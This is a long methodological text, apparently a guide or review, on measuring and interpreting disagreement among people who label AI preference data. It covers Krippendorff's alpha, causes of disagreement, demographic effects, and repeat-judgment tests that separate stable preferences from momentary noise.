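| 2 | B | **A** | B | B | B |
| 3 | A | A | **B** | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | B | **A** | B |
| 5 | A | A | A | A | **B** |

Both tables have 14 votes for A and 11 for B, and each of the five comparisons adds 1 to the off-diagonal cell. Alpha is therefore 1 − 24 × 5/(14 × 11), or 0.22, in both. The calculation ignores who cast each vote, so reassigning a comparison's labels among its annotators doesn't change the result.

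A developer who has kept the annotators' identities can also look for one annotator who disagrees with the rest, a method that Krippendorff suggested, according to Reidsma and Carletta. Removing Mia from the lone-dissenter table raises alpha to 1. In the table of scattered dissents, removing any one annotator leaves alpha between 0.21 and 0.24. Krippendorff's *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008) proposes separate measures of systematic and random disagreement for use alongside alpha.

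Knowing who disagreed doesn't explain why they did. Mia may have different tastes from the other annotators, or she may have confused the two buttons and reversed every choice. The dissenting votes scattered across annotators could be slips, or each person could hold one sincere minority view. Showing people the same comparisons again would reveal many of the slips, but not a mistake that someone makes every time.

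Patterned disagreement can harm training more than random disagreement does. Reidsma and Carletta created 3,000 artificial examples with known labels and corrupted the labels to imitate human coders. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted examples and tested it on the other 1,000, against both the corrupted labels and the true ones. When the errors were random, they had little effect on what the network learned, even at very low kappa, and it scored higher against the true labels than the corrupted ones. When the simulated coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, which raised its score on the usual test against corrupted labels. If the real pattern in the data was weak, this inflated the test results even at a kappa above 0.8.

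The simulation used five categories and a single input feature, so its exact figures don't apply to reward models, but the mechanism does. If annotators always favour longer responses, a reward model can learn that habit and score well on held-out labels from the same people, and a threshold for alpha would not detect it.

### Raising agreement or keeping the variation

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) makes a practical case for reducing disagreement. People get tired, lose concentration and misread vague guidelines in subjective tasks as well as objective ones, and treating every label as equally valid keeps that noise. Kraus and Kroll recommend clear instructions, practice rounds, short sessions and a small pilot to check whether a clearer task would remove the disagreements. Krippendorff's concern about meaning adds a further reason. If nobody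 can tell whether "better" meant more accurate or more pleasant to read, a vote share of 60% is as hard to interpret as a majority label.

Those who want to keep the variation accept much of this. Xu and colleagues cite Aroyo and Welty, who argued in 2015 that disagreement is often legitimate, and Plank, whose idea of human label variation excludes plain mistakes such as misclicks. They would reduce such mistakes through training, clearer guidelines and better interfaces, but they oppose treating all the remaining disagreement as error. They answer the objection that a system must eventually settle on one answer by pointing out that a court issues one binding ruling and still records the dissenting opinions.

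For preference data, Xu and colleagues rely mainly on Zhang and colleagues' finding that fewer than a quarter of the disagreements they examined were pure error. Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes by hand, with an alpha of 0.68 on MultiPref and 0.62 on HelpSteer2, so the finding is tentative at best by Krippendorff's standard. Xu and colleagues also concede that telling errors from legitimate variation is still hard in practice.

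The dispute is therefore over the disagreement that remains once the instructions are clear. Baden and colleagues, who are content analysts, say that their field's universal response is to narrow the instructions further. They object that some texts support more than one reading, and that forcing coders to agree on one is "buying reliability at the cost of validity". Their example is a columnist's tweet from the 2020 US election campaign: "Trump's going to get re-elected, isn't he?" A coder could reasonably record this as a prediction of victory or as an open question. A rule that made every coder choose "victory" would raise alpha, but the tweet would still be just as ambiguous.

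They object to such rules only when the rules suppress a difference in meaning. When a politician says that Trump "will likely not win", coders can record a likely defeat or an unlikely victory, and a rule that picks one loses little meaning.

Baden and colleagues define valid disagreement as disagreement that replicates, meaning that a second group of coders would divide in much the same way. This requirement is useful but weak, because two large groups choosing labels by coin toss would also both divide about evenly.

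Kraus and Kroll retell a cautionary tale about UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting their coders to agree, and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

The same thing can happen with preference data. Suppose a developer wants to know which response most users would choose, and each annotator independently gets this right 75% of the time. Alpha is 0.25 if the two responses are named at random, and the majority of five annotators is right about 90% of the time. The developer then adds a rule that the longer response always wins, although most users prefer the longer response in only 60% of comparisons. Alpha rises to 1, but accuracy falls to 60%, and hiring more annotators will not raise it.

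Agreement can be misleading even when no bad rule caused it. de Langis and colleagues found that annotators often chose before they had finished reading, so all three could miss a mistake in the last paragraph. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) had 46 language models sort 150 synthetic refugee interviews into a fixed list of needs, such as food and housing. Several models were about as reliable as experienced human coders, but models differed in how well they recognised needs that speakers expressed only indirectly.

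Kraus and Kroll try to settle the dispute by type of task, using a scale that Potter and Levine-Donnerstein proposed in 1999. Manifest content, such as how often the name "Susan" appears in a document, is at one end, and any disagreement about it is a mistake. Latent pattern content, such as what an image shows, is in the middle. Good guidelines can define this kind of task well, but some images are ambiguous. Latent projective content, such as whether a remark is sexist, is at the other end, and people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience to judge it. Kraus and Kroll would remove disagreement about manifest content. For the other two kinds of task, they would reduce the noise as far as possible and preserve the disagreement that remains.

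Preference datasets usually mix manifest and projective content. Checking which of two answers gets a sum right is close to manifest, while choosing between two poems is mostly projective. If a pilot contains equal numbers of each, and annotators split 95 to 5 on the sums and 60 to 40 on the poems, alpha is 0.425 overall, but 0.81 for the sums and 0.04 for the poems. The developer can then leave the instructions for the sums alone and look into why annotators disagree about the poems.

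## Why people disagree about AI responses

When annotators split 60 to 40 on poems, the easiest way to start finding out why is to read the poems. The developer should draw a random sample from all the disputed comparisons in the pilot, because the disputes that staff remember and share tend to be about politics or safety. At least two people then read the sample separately. For each comparison, they write down how the responses differ and which differences could have led a careful person to each choice, listing several causes if several apply. A short written reason from each annotator helps a great deal, since without one the readers have to guess why the annotator made that choice.

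It also helps to include comparisons on which everyone agreed, without telling the readers which ones they are. Almost any two AI responses differ in length, so a reader who knows that people disagreed will readily attribute the disagreement to length. If readers note a marked difference in length in 40% of the disputed comparisons and 40% of the undisputed ones, length probably didn't cause the disagreement.

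### Ten causes in two datasets

Zhang and colleagues read disputed comparisons from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose prompts come mainly from real users. MultiPref's judgments came from 189 people and HelpSteer2's scores from about 1,000 US crowdworkers. MultiPref's annotators could mark a preference as slight or significant. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point gap between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

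The figures reported earlier, 39% for MultiPref and 24% for HelpSteer2, come from a rule under which one significant vote for A and one slight vote for B are enough to make a comparison "diverging". If both sides must have a significant preference, the figures fall to 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2, making HelpSteer2 the more divided dataset.

The researchers developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging comparisons in each dataset. Three of the researchers then independently labelled another 50 from each to test whether the list was usable.

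| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings in a comparison of two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
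| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Errors | An answer about number theory that recommends the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat explained with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusing or agreeing to list acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Declining or attempting a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
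| Complying or refusing | Helping or not with a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of objecting to a question about why Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |

Each column adds up to about 160%, because many comparisons had more than one cause. With samples this small, a figure of 20% could easily be off by eight percentage points in either direction.

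The three coders often chose different causes. When two coders counted as agreeing only if they listed exactly the same causes, Cohen's kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. The alphas reported earlier, 0.68 and 0.62, are higher because Zhang and colleagues calculated them with MASI, a difference function that gives partial credit for overlapping lists. If one coder lists verbosity and another lists verbosity and format, the MASI distance between them is 2/3, where 0 means identical lists and 1 means nothing in common.

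Most of the causes in the table are taste or missing context. Length, layout and literary style are largely matters of taste, while the right level of detail about Schrödinger's cat depends on how much physics the user knows. Values are most likely to matter in the safety row and the two rows about whether and how to refuse. Those three rows cover at most 41% of the disputes in MultiPref and 4% in HelpSteer2, and less if they overlap. Much of that gap probably comes from the prompts, because MultiPref includes some from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests. A developer can't assume that a new set of prompts will produce the same mix of causes.

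The "errors" row counts mistakes in the AI responses that some annotators missed or thought unimportant. It does not count annotators' own slips, such as clicking the wrong button, which leave no trace in the text of the responses. Even when a slip caused the disagreement, a reader looking for a cause in the text will usually find a plausible one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than annotation errors. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that in most disputed comparisons a reasonable person could have chosen either response.

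Better tools can help annotators notice mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a project to clean up preference data, notes that annotators may not be experts in every kind of maths and coding problem they judge. People working without AI tools reached agreement rates of 81% and 76% in two sets of results, while a procedure that combined human guidance, a language model and retrieved examples reached 93% and 84%. Some of that gain may be real accuracy, but a shared assistant can also lead everyone to the same wrong answer.

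### Missing context and unclear instructions

Whether coffee is good for you may depend on whether you have high blood pressure. An annotator who sees only the question "Is coffee good for you?" has to imagine who is asking, and two annotators may imagine different people.

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested whether supplying the details missing from a query makes people agree. They started with 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models. Three language models all classified 1,881 of these as needing more context, and the researchers used the models to write follow-up questions and answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes." They then compared human judgments made with and without this context, using three judges per comparison and three pairs of AI models.

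Agreement was about 3 to 9 percentage points higher among judges who had context, but only one of the six differences was statistically significant. Those judges also gave fewer reasons based on style, tone or length. Agreement was measured as the average share of judgments that matched the majority, which is high even when people guess. Three people choosing between two responses by coin toss would score 75%, or somewhat less if they sometimes called a tie. Judges without context scored 66% to 71%, about what guessing would produce, and judges with context scored 71% to 76%. Context probably helps, but most of the disagreement remained.

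Annotators can also agree about both responses but interpret the instructions differently. If they are asked to pick the more "helpful" response to the question about disciplining a pet, one annotator may look for the response that does what the user asked, and another for the one that is better for the user and the pet. Zhang and colleagues' list doesn't include this kind of disagreement because they were looking for differences between the responses.

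Language models offer a cheap way to find ambiguous cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used texts that three people had classified. It called a text clear if two of the people agreed and ambiguous if they didn't, then compared the language models' labels with the third person's. The models' disagreements with that person were concentrated in the ambiguous texts. On those texts, the models also disagreed more with one another, and most were more likely to change their answers after a small change to the prompt.

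A developer could give the pilot study's instructions to several models, in several wordings, and look at the comparisons where the answers differ. Someone still has to read those comparisons, because either an unclear instruction or an ambiguous response could make the answers differ.

### Differences between groups

If disagreement reflects differing values, it might follow gender, politics or ethnicity. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities. The responses came from a model without safety filters, so some were very offensive. About three people rated each response. On any given quality, their ratings differed for about 85% of the responses, counting differences of as little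 as one step on the five-point scale.

The researchers used a regression to estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. These were the statistically significant differences:

| Quality rated | Group | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men | Women | 0.82 |
| Stereotypical bias | Men | Women | 0.79 |
| Helpfulness | Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | 0.59 |
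| Sensitivity | Conservatives | Liberals | 1.28 |
| Sensitivity | Black participants | White participants | 1.58 |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives | Liberals | 1.27 |
| Emotional awareness | Black participants | White participants | 1.44 |

The paper's abstract describes the first row as men rating responses "18% less toxic", which misreads an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 0.82 means that if half of the women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of comparable men would. The largest effect in the table, an odds ratio of 0.59 for helpfulness, would lower 50% to about 37%.

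People in the same group disagreed nearly as much as one would expect from a mixed crowd. For toxicity, alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.35 among White and 0.44 among Black participants. If group membership were the main cause of the disagreement, alpha within each group would be high. The gender figures are the most informative, because neither politics nor ethnicity had a significant effect on toxicity ratings. If 50% of one group's ratings are "yes" and 45% of another's are, group membership accounts for only about a quarter of one percent of the variation in those ratings.

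The survey also asked people to rate responses one at a time, so some of its group differences might vanish when people compare two responses. If men rate every response as slightly less toxic than women do, that difference won't affect which of two responses each person finds more toxic.

Two groups can give the same average rating and still disagree sharply about particular items. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined items with polarised toxicity or hate-speech labels and found that annotators' ethnicity and gender consistently helped to explain the split. According to *Beyond Consensus*, group identity influences labels most in socially charged tasks, but does not consistently explain differences in tasks such as judging how similar two words are.

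Alpha does not show whether disagreement comes from differences between groups of annotators. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports similarly low alphas for a toxicity dataset (0.27) and a dataset on the safety of AI conversations (0.24). Demographic details helped to predict the ratings in the first but helped little in the second. A politeness dataset had the highest alpha, 0.44, and still showed a strong effect of race.

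Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, trained language models to predict individual ratings from different kinds of information about the rater. Examples of the person's earlier ratings generally helped most, followed by "value profiles", which are short descriptions of the person's values that a language model inferred from those ratings. Demographic details generally added little, although political affiliation helped a great deal in a US opinion survey.

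In the opinion survey and a toxicity dataset, dividing people into just two groups by value profile captured more than half of the useful information in their individual profiles. Grouping worked less well for hate speech and moral judgments. People therefore differ in systematic ways that the usual demographic categories often miss. Some of these differences may not reflect values, since a profile built from ratings can also reflect habits such as rating harshly.

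### Experts and crowdworkers

MultiPref used both experts and crowdworkers, so researchers can test whether the choice of annotators changes the labels. *Whose Gold?* focuses on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, so it needs no tie-breaking rule. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these, including cases where one pair called a tie. The two pairs chose opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 comparisons. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the researchers who built the benchmark and the experts they recruited chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

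These reversals could occur by chance even if experts and crowdworkers have the same preferences. If all four annotators are interchangeable and their votes split 2 to 2, there are six equally likely ways to choose which two voted for A. In two of the six, both experts vote one way and both crowdworkers vote the other. A third of even splits would therefore be reversals, so about 800 even splits among MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons would be enough to produce all 265. Shuffling the "expert" and "crowd" labels within each comparison and recounting the reversals would show how many to expect by chance.

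The pools differed about as often when one of the two AI models was much stronger overall as when the models were closely matched. So pairing a strong model with a weak one does not guarantee comparisons that are easy to judge.

Averaging hides much of this disagreement. MultiPref's six AI models ranked in the same order by win rate with the experts' labels as with the crowdworkers'. Switching between the two groups typically changed a model's win rate by about two percentage points, less than the gap between most of the models. *Whose Gold?* estimates that the switch would still have changed the order in 28% of resampled datasets. With ten models spread over the same range, the chance that at least one would change places is 86%, and with twenty it is above 99.9%.

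Three open-weight language models used as judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The cause is unknown. The order of the two responses had a larger effect, since swapping them reversed the judges' verdicts on 24% to 45% of comparisons. A developer who tests an AI judge against human labels should therefore report who provided the labels and show the judge each pair in both orders.

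AI judges' verdicts also give little indication of whether people disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge given a widely used prompt chose a clear winner in 74% of the MultiPref comparisons where people's preferences diverged and 73% of those where people agreed. When people were divided over whether an AI should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge preferred the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

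### When more than one response is acceptable

People can date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. An annotator might prefer one answer and still accept the other, but if annotators can only pick the better response, their labels won't show that they accept both.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) used Malaysian online discussions to create prompts on topics such as religion, language and work, and showed participants three AI responses to each. Three participants marked each response as acceptable or not, and could accept as many as they liked. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), more than one response was accepted by at least two of the three participants.

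Chua and colleagues argue that the responses reflected different but legitimate cultural views, and some of the participants' written reasons support this. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

The 79% figure is weak evidence for that argument because participants accepted most responses, marking 625 of 963 (65%) acceptable. If each judgment were an independent draw at that rate, at least two of three participants would accept a given response 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more such responses. The sample was also small, at 20 participants, and Chua and colleagues do not present it as representative of Malaysia.

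In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one response to the same prompt. If the form had allowed only one choice, these participants would have had to pick between responses they found acceptable, and a split vote would have overstated their disagreement.

### Five causes and what each calls for

Zhang and colleagues list ten causes of disagreement, which for practical purposes reduce to four. A fifth is that annotators read the criterion differently. The simplest way to tell these causes apart is to consider what would make the annotators agree.

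| Cause | What would settle the disagreement | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Pointing out the mistake | Correct the label, and give annotators better tools or the right expertise |
| Missing context | Stating who is asking and why | Add the context, or include a response that asks for it |
| Differing reading of the criterion | Explaining what "better" means | Rewrite the instructions and collect new labels |
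| Taste | Nothing, but each would accept the other's choice | Keep the split, and let users choose the style where possible |
| Differing values | Nothing, and at least one finds the other's choice unacceptable | Keep each person's label, and decide openly which policy the AI system should follow |

A reviewer can check the possible causes of disagreement over the pet question in this order. If an annotator chose the response that lists methods without noticing that one of them would injure an animal, the vote is an error. If one annotator pictured a dog trainer asking and the other an angry owner, the prompt lacks context. If one judged whether the response did what the user asked and the other judged whether it was safe to publish, the instructions need revising. If none of these explains the disagreement, one annotator may prefer a gentler tone and the other a blunter one. If one of them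 thinks that no AI system should give such advice, however it is phrased, the disagreement is about values.

Chua and colleagues' question about acceptability helps with the last distinction. After an annotator picks a response, the form can ask whether the other one is also acceptable. Two people who choose differently but accept both responses probably differ in taste, and training on either choice would do little harm. If each rejects the other's choice, training on the majority label would produce a system that some users find unacceptable. An annotator may also reject a response for a factual mistake, so the form should ask for a reason.

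Disagreement over many comparisons will have more than one cause, and readers will sometimes differ about which matters most, as Zhang and colleagues' coders did. It makes sense for developers to deal with errors, context and instructions first, because they can fix these and then ask the annotators again. Slips are the hardest errors to recognise by reading, since a careless vote for the shorter response looks the same as a sincere preference for brevity.

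## Testing whether a disagreement is stable

A developer can separate careless votes from sincere ones by using same-annotator repeats for some comparisons, in which a person judges the same two responses again without a reminder of the first answer. Someone who prefers brevity will probably choose the shorter response again, while someone who clicked the wrong button probably won't repeat the mistake.

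Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that some extra test of this kind is necessary, because if each person votes only once on a comparison, the votes alone can't show whether the disagreement is stable, no matter how many people vote.

### What a vote share leaves open

As before, code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. Imagine that one annotator could judge the same comparison many times, each time with no memory of earlier answers, and let m be the average of that person's labels. Someone who always picks A has an m of 1, someone who always picks B has an m of −1, and someone who picks A six times in ten has an m of 0.2. Saravanan and colleagues describe each comparison with three quantities:

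- Mean preference is the average of m over all annotators, the same mu as before.
- Persistent disagreement, or tau, is the variance of m across annotators. It is 0 if everyone has the same m, and 1 if half of them always choose A and the other half always choose B.
- Tie share is the fraction of judgments that would be "equal", "cannot say" or an abstention if the form allowed it. The paper's symbol for it is the Greek letter alpha, but it has nothing to do with Krippendorff's alpha.

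If the form has no tie option, they assume that people without a preference toss a fair coin. The vote share then depends only on mu. An even vote, for example, could come from any of these groups:

| Annotators | tau | Tie share | Vote without a tie option | Agreement when the same person answers twice | Vote with a tie option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers and picks A half the time | 0 | 0 | 50 to 50 | 50% | 50 to 50, no ties |
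| Half always pick A and half always pick B | 1 | 0 | 50 to 50 | 100% | 50 to 50, no ties |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50 to 50 | 50% | All ties |

Repeats pick out the two fixed camps, and a tie option picks out the indifferent group. It takes both to tell all three apart.

Uneven votes have the same problem. A person who would answer "equal" a fraction a of the time can't have an m larger than 1 − a in either direction. Averaging over people gives two limits:

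tie share ≤ 1 − |mu|

tau ≤ 1 − tie share − mu²

Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within these limits is possible. If 60% of a large group vote for A, mu is 0.2, but tau could be anything from 0 to 0.96. Everyone might pick A 60% of the time (tau = 0), 60% might always pick A and 40% always pick B (tau = 0.96), or 20% might always prefer A while the other 80% see no difference (tau = 0.16). More votes would only make the 60% estimate more precise. Any rule that uses such votes to tell two of these groups apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

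The vote share is even less informative if annotators break ties by habit. Suppose 40% of annotators prefer A, 40% prefer B, and the other 20% see no difference but always pick the longer response, which is A. The vote is 60 to 40 for A, although the annotators with a preference are evenly divided.

Saravanan and colleagues also ran a simulation with 360 comparisons. A third had mostly momentary disagreement, a third had largely persistent disagreement, and a third had many ties. A rule for sorting the comparisons into these three kinds did little better than guessing when it had 512 votes on each comparison and no other data. It identified all three kinds reliably only with both repeats and a tie option. The simulated annotators followed the paper's own model, so the result confirms the algebra but doesn't show that real annotators behave the same way.

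### The repeat formula

To measure tau, a developer needs to know how often people disagree with each other and how often they disagree with themselves. Take one annotator with an average label of m, who picks A with probability (1 + m)/2 and B with probability (1 − m)/2. The chance that this person's answers on two occasions conflict is

2 × (1 + m)/2 × (1 − m)/2 = (1 − m²)/2

Averaging over all annotators gives

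disagreement with oneself = (1 − mean of m²)/2

For two different people drawn at random, the earlier formula applies:

disagreement between people = (1 − mu²)/2

Subtracting the first from the second gives

disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = (mean of m² − mu²)/2 = tau/2

The last step holds because the variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. The formula holds for each comparison, so it also holds when averaged over a set of comparisons.

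Suppose two annotators disagree on 35% of comparisons, and annotators disagree with their own earlier answers 20% of the time. The difference is 0.15, so the average tau is 0.30.

The same two percentages divide up all the variation in the labels. If the names A and B are random, so that each gets half the votes, the variance of the labels is 1 and has three parts:

- Differences between comparisons contribute the mean of mu², which is 1 − 2 × 0.35, or 0.30. This is alpha.
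- Stable differences between people contribute tau, which is also 0.30.
- Momentary variation, in which one person answers differently on different occasions, contributes 1 minus the mean of m². This is 2 × 0.20, or 0.40.

Alpha alone doesn't reveal how the other 0.70 divides. With 65% agreement between people, it could divide in any of these ways:

| Agreement with oneself | alpha | Persistent (tau) | Momentary |
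|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

In the top row, annotators disagree with each other no more than they disagree with their own earlier answers, so there are no individual views to preserve. In the bottom row, nearly all the disagreement is between annotators who would give the same answers again.

A tie option divides the momentary variation further. Without one, indifferent annotators have to pick at random, which adds to that variation. Under the model's assumptions, the amount added equals the share of judgments that are ties when the form allows them. If that share is 25%, then 0.25 of the 0.40 comes from making indifferent annotators choose, and the other 0.15 comes from annotators whose answers really vary. If "equal" and "cannot say" share one button, the developer learns only their combined share.

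Disagreement between people should be calculated from pairs of labels by different people, as it is for alpha. Squaring a small panel's average label instead would make tau too low, by 0.20 on average for an evenly divided comparison with five votes.

### What the formula assumes

The proof assumes a person's two answers are independent draws, so the person must not remember the first. If people remember and copy their earlier answers, tau comes out too high. Suppose annotators agree with each other 65% of the time and have no stable differences, so they would also agree with themselves 65% of the time. If they copied a remembered answer on 43% of the repeats, self-agreement would rise to 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.65, or 80%. The formula would then give a tau of 0.30 when the true value is 0.

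People may remember little about their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online participants to choose between AI responses and then explain each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected response as the one they had selected. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. Some who reported no swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered part of it. A long gap between the two judgments is therefore safer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 other items in between, and a separate session where possible.

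Wu interprets the result as evidence that people construct preferences as they answer, instead of reporting ones they already have. The experiment doesn't establish this, because someone could forget which of two unfamiliar texts they chose and still choose the same one next time. Testing for this would require giving the same people the same comparison again.

The length of the gap also determines what counts as stable. If an annotator is in a bad mood all afternoon, the effect of that mood will look persistent in a repeat an hour later but momentary in a repeat the next week. With a gap of a year, people may have changed their minds for good reasons, and the formula counts those changes as momentary variation too.

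The order of the two responses on the screen matters too, because some annotators may always click the response on the left. If the software chooses an order for each person and keeps it for the repeat, these annotators will agree with themselves every time and often disagree with one another, which looks like persistent disagreement. If the software always reverses the order for the repeat, they will contradict themselves every time, and tau will be too low. Choosing the order at random on each occasion correctly counts the habit as momentary variation.

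Finally, both percentages need to come from the same comparisons and the same kind of annotators. If only the most careful annotators return for the second session, self-agreement will be higher than for the whole group, and tau will be too high.

### Repeats in practice

Public preference datasets rarely show the same output to the same person twice, which is partly why Ghafouri and colleagues chose their two datasets over more widely used ones.

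*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examines whether people prefer answers that draw on stored information about them, and includes a small repeat test. Participants compared two answers to one of their own earlier queries on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Preferred the same response three days later |
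|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Total | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Strong preferences seem more stable, but a 15-point gap could easily arise by chance with so few comparisons. The researchers used only the "much better" choices to build their reward model.

The 68% can't be used directly in the formula because it counts a participant who moved from "A slightly better" to "about the same" as having failed to repeat the choice. If all 24 changes were moves to "about the same", and participants forced to choose would have repeated their original choice half the time, self-agreement would be 84%. The figure for a form without ties is therefore between 68% and 84%. There is also no disagreement between people to compare it with, because each participant judged answers to their own queries.

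Repeated ratings can be much more consistent for other kinds of judgment. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and their ratings were highly stable when they rated some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. The researchers also included pairs of identical responses to check attention, and annotators gave these the highest similarity score in 46 of 48 judgments. The same check would work on a preference form with a tie option, where an attentive annotator should call two identical responses equal.

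### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have long known that people's answers can be unstable because they had no opinion to begin with. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, which found that people's answers to several political questions were only weakly related to their own answers at another time. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. A constructed preference differs slightly in that the person forms an opinion while answering, using whatever stands out, so a small change in wording can change the answer. For instance, people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate.

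Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four types, with examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated AI responses on a scale up to 100. In each example, one person rated the same response more than once.

| Type of answer | Example | Ratings | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no opinion, but the person answers anyway | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
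| Constructed preference: an opinion formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the person misreads the task or the response | The AI repeats the user's message word for word | 47, 1 | Fix the form or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference: a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | The AI agrees that a person who leads an insurrection is not good | 63, 85 | Train on it |

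The researchers propose four tests of consistency. Annotators can judge the same item again later, judge a reworded version, see the responses in the opposite order, or judge several items that involve the same value. The researchers take inconsistency over time mainly as a sign of non-attitudes, and sensitivity to wording as a sign of constructed preferences. Since both can make repeated judgments inconsistent, they also consider whether the item gives people anything to have a preference about.

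Researchers searched PRISM for pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had rated, and found that the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). They then classified by hand the 44 of these cases in which the prompt, response and AI model were identical. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, four to be measurement artifacts and one to be a genuine but unsettled preference.

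The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. The researchers compared ratings on seven pairs of similar prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. They considered three of the pairs equivalent in meaning, but in 16.7% of cases an annotator's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a differently worded version 0. In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse, but in 7.9% of cases an annotator rated it as less harmful by more than 15 points.

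### How strong is this evidence?

These results show that individual ratings can be very unstable, but they don't reliably show how often this happens. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 PRISM pairs, but the responses were identical in only 65, so annotators may have had good reason to rate the others differently. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold but 43,933 pairs, the share with a gap of at least 15 points was 55% instead of 20%.

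The PluriHarms analysis has a similar problem. Its headline rate of inconsistency is 36%, but that includes pairs that people ought to rate differently. In one pair, for example, one prompt asks how a school records grades and the other asks what personal details it keeps about students. The researchers' closer analysis found strong inconsistency in 12% of cases. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and not everyone would agree. Annotators rated one version of the reactor request 80 on average and the other 65, which suggests that many of them saw a difference in meaning or were influenced by the wording in the same way.

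The researchers acknowledge that their classification of the 44 PRISM cases depends on judgment. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about such content. But a person might give a polite greeting 100 because nothing is wrong with it, and 50 on another day because nothing is special about it. That would be uncertainty about how to use the scale, which matters less when people choose between two responses. Because all 44 cases were already inconsistent, the 57% classified as non-attitudes is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

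The finding that majority verdicts on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts is based on how much each annotator's ratings varied across prompts on the same theme, not on repeated ratings of the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance in random sets of the same person's ratings, and took a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency. But the prompts within a theme differ, so someone who thinks half of the privacy prompts are harmless and the other half dangerous will have a high ratio even if they would rate every prompt the same way again.

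Annotators with lower ratios rated content 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes the overall verdict more permissive. A ceiling effect could explain at least part of the difference. When a theme is so serious that someone rates every prompt near 100, the ratings have little room to vary, so a high average tends to come with a low ratio. Comparing each person with their own random sets corrects for how widely that person uses the scale, but not for this difference between themes.

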